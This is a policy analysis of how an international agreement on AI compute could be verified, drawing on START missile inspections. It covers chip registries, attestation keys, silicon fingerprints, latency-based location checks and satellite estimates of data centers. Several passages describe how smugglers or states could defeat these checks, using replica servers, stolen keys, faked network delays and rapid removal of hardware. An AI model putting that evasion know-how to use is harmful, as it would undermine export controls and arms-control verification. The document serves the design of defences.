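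Nuclear inspections give some reason to think companies would accept this. In a report Baker cites, the IAEA said there had been no substantiated case of it disclosing confidential inspection data. The agency was judging its own record, but it also said that no inspected government had complained of such a disclosure. States with nuclear weapons volunteered some of their commercial plants for inspection to ease fears that inspections would put other countries' nuclear industries at a disadvantage. The United States could make a similar offer for its fabs.

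Taiwan, which has the most important plants, is a harder case because China claims the island and does not recognize its government. An agreement between the United States and China would not give inspectors the right to enter TSMC's plants without Taiwan's consent, and Taiwan would be unlikely to welcome Chinese monitors. China might object to signing an agreement with Taiwan as a separate party. Both might accept an international inspection agency, but China would then have to trust a count that its own people had not made.

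A milder version of this problem arose under START at Pavlograd, where American monitors left early because Ukraine disputed how long they could stay. A government that hosts chip plants but has few AI ambitions might also want something in return for allowing monitoring.

If China stayed outside the agreement, the count would miss chips made in its own fabs. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said that China was buying few of Nvidia's H200 chips while it built up its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind". As that gap narrowed, a count in Taiwan would cover less of the world's supply.

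Watching the suppliers of chipmaking machines would help find secret fabs. Only ASML of the Netherlands sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips. But SMIC has made advanced chips with older machines, so inspectors would have to track those too.

Baker's history of nuclear inspections shows the danger of watching only declared plants. In the years before 1991, Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons while the IAEA was inspecting its declared facilities. Some of this work took place in buildings next to the ones being inspected. In three of the four countries where the IAEA later investigated undeclared facilities, it did so mainly because of tips from intelligence agencies. A chip agreement would probably depend on the same kind of help, so Baker's proposal includes the right to inspect suspicious undeclared sites.

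### Chips already sold

Monitors at chip plants could not count the chips that left before they arrived. The Americans had the same problem with missiles that left Votkinsk before monitoring began there in July 1988. But chips are harder to trace, because companies have sold them to private buyers in many countries, and some buyers have resold the chips or rented out their computing power.

Baker's agreement would require states to declare the locations and unique identifiers of the chips they already had. Many governments could not do this today, because they don't know who owns the chips in their territory. Owners who had obtained chips illegally would have a strong reason not to report them. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* reports that Nvidia's B300 chips recently turned up in a data center used by China Telecom, although American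 rules limit who can buy such chips.

Some governments are beginning to collect the information a declaration would need. The American rule of November 2026 requires licenses for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centers there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. These reports would cover only some countries and only some of the chips in those countries.

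Time would help more than it did with missiles. An SS-25 could stay in service for more than 20 years, but an AI chip loses much of its value within a few years as faster ones replace it. The old stock would matter less as the counted plants made more new chips. If output had doubled every year and kept doubling, chips made before monitoring began would be only 25 percent of all chips ever made after two years of monitoring. If an agreement instead froze output at its last level before monitoring, it would take six years to reach that share.

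## Identifying and locating AI chips after sale

A count at the factory would show how many AI chips were made, but not where they went. The best evidence of what happens to them after sale comes from American export controls, which require a license to sell the most advanced chips to Chinese buyers.

### How chips have reached China

Smugglers usually start with a legal sale. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), described how a shell company or distributor imports the chips into Malaysia or another third country, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Some shipments hold a handful of chips and others hold 10,000, which is the low end of what Baker treated as a serious violation.

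Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". The New York Times had already found vendors openly selling H100s at a market in Shenzhen, and the Financial Times later reported that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion had reached China in three months.

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men connected to the American server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. *Nvidia закручивает гайки* (2026), a Russian-language news report, values the scheme at about $2.5 billion.

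Most published figures are in dollars. If each chip cost $40,000, including its share of the server, $1 billion would buy 25,000 chips and $2.5 billion would buy 62,500. Both chip counts fall within Baker's range for a serious violation. But the $1 billion figure is a newspaper's estimate, and the $2.5 billion figure comes from a case that prosecutors still had to prove.

Investigators can trace far fewer chips than they suspect are smuggled. According to the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, the nonprofit C4ADS examined transactions from 2022 to 2025 and identified $13.4 million in Nvidia chips moving along regional smuggling routes. It also linked $4.6 billion in hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the American and Singaporean governments are investigating. Those purchases do not show that the chips went to China. Megaspeed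 denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says Nvidia has counted all of its chips there.

### The number on the label

Chips and servers carry printed serial numbers, much as missiles did. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how inspectors could visit a data center, read the numbers on a random sample of chips and compare them with those the owner had reported to the Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS.

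The Super Micro case shows how a cheater could defeat this check. Prosecutors say the servers were already in China, and the conspirators set out non-working replicas with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers in their place. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the data center's law firm during the inspection. A dummy server only has to look right in a rack, whereas inspectors would have measured a dummy missile and watched its destruction.

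Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of the people they meet against names submitted in advance, look for tampering on the labels and test whether the equipment works. They also suggest using serial numbers only to screen chips, then switching on a chip to confirm its identity electronically. With the serial number alone, a foreign inspector would learn only that someone had attached the right label.

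### A secret key in the chip

Modern AI chips contain a cryptographic key that the maker builds into each one. The key has two halves. The private half stays inside the chip, and anyone may know the public half. A chip can use them to identify itself, a process called attestation:

1. The verifier sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns the result.
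3. The verifier uses the public key to confirm that only that private key could have produced the signature.

The number is new each time, so replaying an old reply would not help a cheater. Relabeling the chip would not help either, because its key would stay the same.

Nvidia uses attestation in Fleet Intelligence, its software for monitoring large numbers of chips. Each chip signs measurements of its configuration, and a service that Nvidia runs compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. Fleet Intelligence offers this for Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100s on sale in Shenzhen.

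A cheat with physical access to a chip might steal its key. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia did not design the system to withstand advanced physical attacks. An attacker could use an ion beam or a laser microscope to reach the circuits that hold the key. One computer loaded with 10,000 stolen keys could then respond in place of 10,000 missing chips.

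The attacker would have to extract each chip's key separately without ruining the chip, since a ruined chip would not be worth smuggling. If that cost $1,000 a chip, 10,000 keys would cost $10 million, a small fraction of the chips' price. If it cost $50,000 a chip, smuggling would no longer be profitable. The key's security therefore depends heavily on the cost of extracting it, which nobody has published for these chips.

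Attackers might also exploit flaws in firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reports that H100s appear to have protection against reinstalling older, less secure firmware, but that this protection is probably inadequate. A reliable system might therefore need new chips.

A foreign inspector would also have to trust the maker. Under an agreement between the United States and China, Chinese inspectors checking an Nvidia chip would have to trust Nvidia that its key belonged to one real chip, but the American government could order Nvidia to put the same key in two chips. American inspectors would have the same problem with chips from Huawei, a Chinese maker.

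According to Intel (2026), its service can check attestations from Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips. That gives a buyer a check by a company other than Nvidia, but Intel is also American, and it did not make the keys. Monitors at the packaging plant could do more by recording each chip's public key after the final test, which would let them detect a second chip with the same key passing through the plant.

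### A fingerprint from manufacturing

Small manufacturing differences in the silicon make the timing of signals slightly different in every chip, and software can measure this. Engineers call a circuit with a unique response that can't be copied a physically unclonable function. Sandia's reflective missile tag relied on the same principle.

Tee and Happel propose using such a fingerprint instead of a key. Their program makes the chip's many processors race to add one to a shared counter and records the order in which they do so, which varies from chip to chip. The verifier sends a number called a seed, which changes which parts of the chip take part and how long each waits. Each seed gives a different fingerprint, so a cheat cannot reuse a recorded answer.

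The test used 24 Nvidia H200 chips rented from a cloud provider and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds. For each chip and seed, eight runs served as the reference, and the other two were matched against them. The closest match was the correct chip 98.8 percent of the time. Using the better of the two runs identified the correct chip every time, although the test was so small that the true rate could be as low as 98.5 percent.

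A data center may hold thousands of times as many chips, which raises the chance that one chip's fingerprint will closely match another's. If the program wrongly rejected 1 percent of chips, checking 100,000 would produce 1,000 false alarms. The ultrasonic missile tag had the same fault. Tee and Happel also have not yet shown that a fingerprint stays the same after transport, temperature changes or years of use.

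Registration would take time too. The verifier has to measure the answer to every seed before selling or releasing the chip, and can use each seed only once. Each run took about 2.9 seconds. One check a week for five years would need 260 seeds, and running each seed eight times would take about 1.7 hours per chip. Checking daily would raise that to almost 12 hours.

Fingerprints would suit a foreign inspector better than keys in one respect, because the maker has no secret to leak or misuse. Inspectors who had registered a chip at the factory could later identify it by running their own program on it. But the owner would have to let them run foreign software on an expensive machine, and an attacker might learn to imitate the chip. Tee and Happel say that ruling out imitation would take several rounds of attacks and repairs. They suggest developing many fingerprinting programs, so that a cheat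 who had defeated some could not be sure of defeating the next.

### Timing a chip's reply

A chip that can identify itself can also show roughly where it is. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the random number and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

**Maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2**

Light in optical fiber travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip can be at most 100 km away for each millisecond of round-trip time. Radio signals through the air travel faster, about 300 km in a millisecond, so a careful verifier would allow 150 km per millisecond.

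| Round trip | Farthest possible by fiber | Farthest possible by radio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 8 ms | 800 km | 1,200 km |
| 13 ms | 1,300 km | 1,950 km |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

Suppose a chip is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur and the landmark is in Singapore, about 300 km away. If the reply takes 8 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,200 km from Singapore, even if the signals traveled at the speed of light. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 km away, so the chip is not there. A reply over a straight fiber would have taken 3 milliseconds. Detours in the network and the time the chip needs to sign the reply account for the other five.

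Those extra delays are the main source of error, and they always make the chip look farther away than it is. If the reply took 25 milliseconds, the chip could be in Kuala Lumpur on a slow connection or in China on a fast one. The verifier could not tell which, and would have no proof of cheating. An owner who is cheating can always add delay and blame a bad connection, so an agreement would have to require owners to keep the connection fast enough to pass the test.

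Verifiers can get a more precise position by combining several landmarks. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes methods that use past delays from each landmark to calculate the most likely location. These methods help when no one is disguising the chip's location, but someone hiding a chip can imitate ordinary delays. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a smuggler could use private fiber to make a chip seem to be somewhere else. If replies from Kuala Lumpur normally took 25 milliseconds, a chip in Hainan on a direct cable could reply faster than that, though the speed of light would prevent it from replying in under 13 milliseconds.

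The method is weakest near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply from the chip in less than a millisecond to show that the chip wasn't in China. To get a reply that fast, the landmark would almost have to be in the same building as the chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest dense networks of landmarks near high-risk countries. They also note that someone who took control of a landmark could falsify its measurements.

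Fingerprints are still too slow for locating chips by reply time. If a cheater found a way to run the 2.9-second program 1 percent faster, the 29 milliseconds saved would hide an extra 2,900 km of fiber. Landmarks could instead time replies signed with a key. Inspectors could use the fingerprint on site, with the server disconnected from its network, to check that the key was still in the right chip.

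Avellar and Grunewald report that researchers have tried a rudimentary version of the timing check on H100s. They estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and a landmark network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, and they think governments could introduce the method in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates two to four years. The estimates probably differ partly because an agreement between rivals would need stronger protection than a check meant to make smuggling more expensive.

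Timing can locate a chip only when it is on and connected. Smugglers usually divert chips in transit, while they are still in boxes, so a landmark would show only that some chips had never replied. If the buyer had to connect each chip within, say, 30 days of delivery, a missed deadline could prompt an inspection. By then the seller's shell company might have vanished, but the government would know which chips to look for and who had last owned them.

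### What Nvidia now requires

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool for data center operators, in December 2025. Customers install the software themselves, and it estimates GPU locations from network delays. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs judged it unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline to use it.

Nvidia has since made the software harder to decline. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to enroll to become official partners, a status that gives them preferred access to scarce chips. On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the software already covers more than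 100,000 chips and will let Nvidia verify identities and locations during BIS inspections. Nvidia also plans to visit customers after delivery, but has not said what happens to those that don't comply.

This gives Nvidia leverage over companies that want to keep buying from it, but little over a shell company that intends to disappear after one purchase. The requirement also depends on the seller knowing who the buyer is, and in the smuggling cases the seller did not.

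### A registry compared with the missile ledger

Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS create a central registry of chips' serial numbers and owners. BIS currently has license applications and export filings, which show how many chips companies have shipped but not how many are at a site today. Only certain approved data centers have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

A registry could work much like START's database, with notices whenever a chip was sold, moved or scrapped. The differences are mostly in scale and in who does the reporting:

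| | START's missile ledger | A possible chip registry |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Hundreds of mobile missiles | Millions of chips |
| Who reports | Governments | Makers, server builders, distributors, resellers and data centers |
| Entry | Owner reports the number; monitors read it at the gate | Maker reports the serial number and public key after the final test |
| Movement | Notice within 48 hours after a spare missile arrives | Notice before a sale or transfer, then a signed reply from the new site |
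| Exit | Inspectors watch the destruction | Owner returns the dead chip or destroys it before a witness |
| Later check | Inspections at declared sites | Inspections, timed replies and requests to return chips |

The notice before a sale would matter most. START could allow a late notice for a spare missile because the same government owned it throughout the trip. A chip changes owners on the way, and one of them may be a front company. Nvidia sells some chips to server builders, and those chips may then pass through a distributor and a reseller before reaching a data center. Under current American law, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what a later owner does unless they know that it intends to divert the chips.

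If a million chips a year were each sold four times, in servers of eight, the registry would receive 500,000 notices. A computer could easily process them, but if one in a thousand contained a mistake, staff would have to resolve 500 discrepancies a year, many in countries where they had no power to demand records.

An owner could also cheat by reporting working chips as broken and selling them. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, a fleet of a million would lose 4,500 a year. If owners falsely reported another 10,000 as broken in one year, the total would more than triple. Spreading those false reports over five years would raise the annual total by 44 percent, which an owner could blame on heat or heavy use. Requiring owners to hand over the chips they report as broken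 would prevent this.

BIS could also pick chips from the registry at random and ask their owners to send them to an American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. The embassy or consulate would check each chip and return it, and BIS could lend replacements to limit the disruption. In a fleet of a million chips with 10,000 missing, 230 requests would have a 90 percent chance of including at least one missing chip.

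The short deadline should prevent a holder from retrieving a chip from China in time, though it may not always do so, since a flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours. But a smuggler who had sold the chip would have to find the buyer, buy it back and carry it across two borders. Copying the missing chip's serial number onto another chip would be easier, so embassy staff would need to check the key of the chip they were shown as well.

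Random returns would not find chips that nobody had registered.

### The Chip Security Act

The United States does not yet require exporters to track chips, but Congress is close to requiring it. The first version of the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every chip the bill covered.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a softer version in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, a report in Korean, gives the vote as 42 to 0 and notes that the bill no longer forced companies to build in tracking technology. The text that Representative Bill Huizenga offered for the annual defense bill shows how much choice that left. Under Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, Commerce would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism"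 on exported AI chips. This could be:

- regular on-site audits or inventories
- regular statements from an American company, or another company that Commerce considered reliable, that all its chips were accounted for
- timed replies to a landmark server
- any other method that could show with "significant confidence" that nobody had diverted the chip

The second option resembles START's declarations without the inspections. It would suit large American cloud companies, which control their own data centers and have little reason to smuggle. It would be much weaker if Commerce accepted statements from smaller foreign companies.

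The amendment would also allow something close to a registry. Commerce could, but would not have to, keep a record of each exported chip, with its location and current user, and require anyone who made, sold or shipped the chip to provide the information. Chips inside the United States are exempt, and so are companies such as TSMC that make chips to other companies' designs. Commerce could also waive the requirements if they put American companies at too great a disadvantage.

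Enforcement would be modest. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more full-time-equivalent staff, costing a total of $12 million through 2031. That might pay for rules and reports, but hardly for visits to data centers across Southeast Asia.

As of 4 December 2026, the bill was not yet law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, had agreed to include it in the final defense bill with few changes. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Trump administration had discussed the measure with lawmakers but had not endorsed it.

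Two other bills in the package would give Congress more control over chip exports and press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. A separate bill would give 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected to people who report smuggling. It passed the Senate in May 2026, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Informers could find things that a landmark cannot, such as the warehouse where someone changes the labels.

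### Objections from makers and buyers

Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had argued that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. Nvidia weakened that argument by requiring customers to use its own tracking software. The objection is still reasonable if "feasible" means that tracking must work even against a government that can open chips in a laboratory.

Chipmakers also worry that a tracking feature could give hackers a way in, and that foreign buyers will suspect a hidden off switch. Chinese authorities have accused Nvidia of building in backdoors and kill switches, which Nvidia denies, according to Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location*. Nvidia says the Fleet Intelligence agent only reads data and cannot change a machine's settings, and it has published the agent's code so customers can check. Huizenga's amendment would not direct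 Commerce to require a kill switch or anything that "meaningfully" weakened a chip's security.

The same caution limits protection against key theft. The amendment would not direct Commerce to require location checks that need hardware changes, but a key that could survive a laboratory attack may need such changes. This weakness is probably acceptable in a rule against smugglers, because stealing keys would add to their costs, but it would be unsafe in an agreement between the United States and China.

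Buyers may fear that location checks will become surveillance. Fleet Intelligence collects more than a location check needs, including data on power and use, which could reveal when a company was training a large model. A timed reply needs only a random number and a signature, and gives a rough position. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a way to reveal even less. A chip with a protected security processor could time its own signals to a landmark without identifying itself, then issue a signed statement that it was in a permitted area. The verifier would not see the measurement, but would have to trust the processor completely.

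States have accepted more intrusive disclosure before. Baker points out that nearly all of them have declared the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that Washington and Moscow exchanged the locations of their missile bases. Private buyers have less reason to accept disclosure, since they gain nothing directly from arms control.

Registration could also make used chips harder to sell. A chip that Commerce had approved for one site in Malaysia might need new paperwork before a buyer in Thailand could use it. Chips lose value quickly, so the harm to sellers would depend largely on how fast the registry approved transfers. The registry might also help honest resellers, because buyers could check it to avoid paying for chips that had been reported missing.

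## Observing data centers and movable computing

A registry covers only the chips listed in it. To find the others, a government would have to look for the buildings that house them, much as each side used satellites to look for mobile launchers under START. The treaty made the launchers easier to see by requiring crews to open shelter roofs and park them outside on request.

The same request would achieve little at a data center, where chips sit inside servers in closed steel cabinets called racks. If the owner opened the roof, a satellite would photograph the tops of the racks. Wheeling the racks outside would interrupt the work, and the photograph still wouldn't show which chips they held, if any. Analysts instead measure what they can see outside the building and use it to infer what chips are inside.

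### What a satellite can see

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, images with a resolution of 50 centimeters or better let analysts identify a large data center's flat-roofed hall, rows of backup generators, electrical substation and cooling equipment with fans. A warehouse may be just as large, but usually has only trucks and loading areas around it.

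Researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power use. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that satellites cannot see chips, but argues that images allow broad estimates of a site's capacity. Images also provide a check on company announcements, which did not always match what the images showed at the two sites the federation examined, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis.

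### From fans to chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how that research institute estimates computing power from cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling capacity indicates how much power the computers can draw. One of its examples is a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska:

1. The image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, gives them a total capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit document gives almost the same figure.
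2. Some of that heat comes from lights and power supplies. For a Google site, this overhead should be a factor of between 1 and 1.2. A factor of 1.1 leaves 191 MW for the computers, which analysts call IT power.
3. An Nvidia H100 draws about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server. Epoch AI adds 14 percent for other computing equipment, which makes 1.48 kilowatts.

**210.5 MW ÷ 1.1 ÷ 1.48 kW ≈ 129,000 H100s**

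Google mostly uses its own chips, so the last step is hypothetical. Analysts usually have to guess the chip type from what the owner is known to have bought or made, then convert the result into "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s with the same computing speed. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the whole Omaha site has about 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Chinese site with Huawei chips that has about 81,000 on 170 MW. Colossus 2, in Memphis, has 1.112 million on 946 MW.

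| If the building's chips were like those at | H100-equivalents per MW | Estimate for 191 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 480 | 91,000 |
| Google Omaha, whole site | 840 | 160,000 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,180 | 225,000 |

The power estimate is also uncertain. Epoch AI thinks its figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. For the Omaha building, that means 137 to 268 MW, or 92,000 to 181,000 H100s. The difference of 89,000 chips is almost as large as the biggest violation Baker considered, 100,000 chips. An image could not show whether the owner of such a building had secretly added 10,000 chips.

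Where Epoch AI could compare its model's estimates with another figure, they were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. Epoch AI had adjusted the model using some of the same data, so errors may be larger at new sites. It once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of chips. Trackers also disagree. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI expected an Amazon site in Indiana to be the first to reach one gigawatt, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

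An agreement could reduce these errors by making owners declare their chip types and cooling equipment. Satellite photographs could then show whether the equipment outside matched the declaration. This would be the closest counterpart to an open display, because owners would be helping the other side interpret its photographs.

By November 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts. It estimated that they held 45 percent of the world's AI computing power, though the share could be from 30 to 78 percent. The Amazon site in Indiana was the largest by power, at 1,037 MW, and Colossus 2 was the largest by computing power. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the power of the site with the most power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

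This is impressive for a group working from public sources, but the sites' owners were mostly not hiding them. Epoch AI found many of the sites through news reports, company announcements and building permits, so its work is better evidence that outsiders can measure a known site than that they can find a secret one. Epoch AI acknowledges that sites under 100 MW are easy to miss and could add up to a significant amount of computing.

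### Declared sites and visits

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by researchers, would require governments to gather AI chips into declared and monitored sites, similar to START's restricted areas. The draft suggests that governments could do this in stages, declaring sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days. It acknowledges that this would give governments time to hide chips before the lower threshold applied.

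Declared sites suit chips better than they suited mobile missiles, because a server has little reason to leave its data center except for repair, replacement or sale. Missile launchers had good reason to leave their restricted areas, so inspectors could not treat an empty shelter as a violation. If inspectors found declared chips missing, the owner would have to account for each one.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes that inspectors catalogue the chips' identifiers and compare them with the owner's declaration. A site with 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips would have about 1,400 racks, at 72 chips per rack. If checking a rack took five minutes, ten inspectors could check them all in about 12 hours. Because they would be checking only labels, they would also need to test a sample of chips electronically to detect replicas.

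Inspectors could also compare a site's electricity use with what its declared chips should need. Suppose an owner declares 10,000 H100s, which would draw at most 14.8 MW. Epoch AI says data centers typically use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity. If the owner claimed an average of 70 percent, they could run 3,000 hidden chips around the clock without exceeding the declared maximum. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says the comparison is difficult at sites that mix old and new chips, or AI chips with other kinds.

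Closer monitoring could reduce that slack. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe a system in which sensors record power use while a separate, secure group of chips reruns parts of the declared work. If the power readings implied more computing than the declared work required, the owner would have to explain the difference. They say cheats could probably get around such systems until researchers make substantial progress.

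### Twelve hours to empty a hall

START gave an owner 12 hours to prepare for a display, which was enough time to drive an extra launcher into the forest. An owner with undeclared servers at a declared site might likewise try to move them out before a visit.

No one seems to have published a measurement of how fast a crew can strip a data hall, but a rough estimate is possible. If two workers with a lift need half an hour to disconnect a server with eight H100s and take it to a truck, removing 10,000 chips, or 1,250 servers, would take 625 team-hours. To finish in 12 hours, the owner would need 52 teams, or 104 workers, and 11 trucks, which a determined government could manage. Removing 100,000 chips in the same time would take more than 1,000 workers and 107 trucks.

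Removing chips would be harder under START's inspection rules than under its display rules. Once inspectors had named a site, the host had an hour to stop missiles from leaving. In that time, the same 52 teams could remove only 832 chips. However, the host would know inspectors were coming before they named a site, and could start clearing the sites it was worried about.

If inspectors visited after the servers had been removed, they would find empty racks, loose power and network cables, and far more cooling than the declared chips needed. Electricity records would show a sudden drop in power use. This evidence would not prove how many chips had been there, because owners often build halls before their chips arrive, but it would give inspectors reason to ask for delivery records and interview staff.

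*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests putting a fence and monitored exits around data centers, modeled on START's factory monitoring, and pointing cameras at the chips inside, so that chips could not leave unnoticed before an inspection. For sites without permanent monitoring, Baker suggests the simpler rule that chips must stay for a minimum time before the owner may move them.

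### Containers and small sites

A computing center can also be small enough to move. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, calculate that 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-meter container. From above, its cooling units would look like ordinary air conditioners, which 43 percent of American commercial buildings have. A hundred such containers could hold 10,000 H100-equivalents.

Containers of chips depend more on outside support than missile launchers do. A launcher can sit in a forest with its engine off and remain a threat. A container needs power to do anything useful, and for training it may have to run for months. A generator powering a container with about 130 kilowatts of servers would burn roughly 800 liters of diesel a day. A hundred containers would need about 80,000 liters a day, or several tanker trucks. Owners would probably park them next to a building with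 a grid connection, which would solve the fuel problem but keep them in one place.

Fixed sites also become hard to recognize as they shrink:

| Site, in H100-equivalents | Power | How it looks from above |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Large cooling equipment, unusual for a building of that size |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | No distinctive equipment |

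Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can mostly find sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them. The main evidence is a program that identified every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. They acknowledge that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity records would have similar limits. Unlike offices, data centers draw power steadily day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines, factories and large refrigerated buildings. The American government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10 gigawatts.

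### Training across distant sites

Small sites matter more if they can work together. In standard training, groups of chips hold identical copies of a model and work on different data. After every step, they exchange corrections to keep the copies identical. *Agora* (2026), which presents a method for training over the internet, explains that this normally requires fast connections, identical chips and a stable set of machines. Even in a central facility, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model.

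Slow connections are the main obstacle to training a model on movable chips. For a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), one full set of corrections takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Sending that over a link of 13 gigabits per second takes 86 seconds. If each step of computing takes five seconds, the chips would be idle about 95 percent of the time.

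Researchers reduce the waiting by compressing the corrections and exchanging them less often. If the groups compressed them tenfold and exchanged them once every 100 steps, they would wait less than 2 percent of the time. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make the finished model worse.

Several teams have tried such methods:

| Run | Parameters | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Four-machine experiment, 2026 | 7 billion | 32 chips on a 13-gigabit network |
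| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Internet, approved participants |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | Internet, approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Internet, open to anyone |

*Covenant-72B* (2026) reports that its model performed about as well as centrally trained models of similar size, such as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. It hypothesizes that the remaining differences come mainly from training data and methods rather than slow connections. The comparison shows that training over the internet can produce a decent model, but not that it can match the best models of 2026, which use far more computing. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) argues that progress in this field may be further along than many researchers realize, citing among other things a public run in 2025 that split a 7.5-billion-parameter model across machines.

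Companies have trained models at a much larger scale over private networks. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centers, using groups of 4,096 chips. Outside estimates put the number of groups at 12 to 19, or about 49,000 to 78,000 chips. Google's fast links let it keep the copies of the model synchronized at every step.

Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a vendor's blog post, says that a Chinese network linking 40 cities reaches 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data center. Without an independent test, that figure is weak evidence. Even if it is accurate, a secret project on such a network would be conspicuous because the network uses about 55,000 km of optical fiber.

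These results undermine a rule that covers only large sites, because an owner could split the work among smaller ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each, or 100,000 chips in total. Each site would need about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. A government could afford this even if splitting the work raised costs by 30 percent. A limit would therefore have to cover all the chips an owner controls, wherever they are.

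The same report suggests limiting connections at declared sites instead, though this would not address hidden sites. Inspectors could divide a site into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links to everything else. The chips could still be used to answer users' questions but could not efficiently help train a large model.

### How much hidden computing would matter

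The answer depends on the limit that the hidden chips would break. Koopmanschap and Barten list proposals that would ban any training run above a set number of calculations. The draft treaty sets it at 10²⁴, another proposal at 10²⁵ and two others at 10²⁷. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit calculations per second. If hidden chips reached 35 percent of that speed, they would need:

| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
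|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.5 months | 4.6 years | 460 years |
| 1,000 | 17 days | 5.5 months | 46 years |
| 10,000 | 2 days | 17 days | 4.6 years |
| 100,000 | 4 hours | 2 days | 5.5 months |

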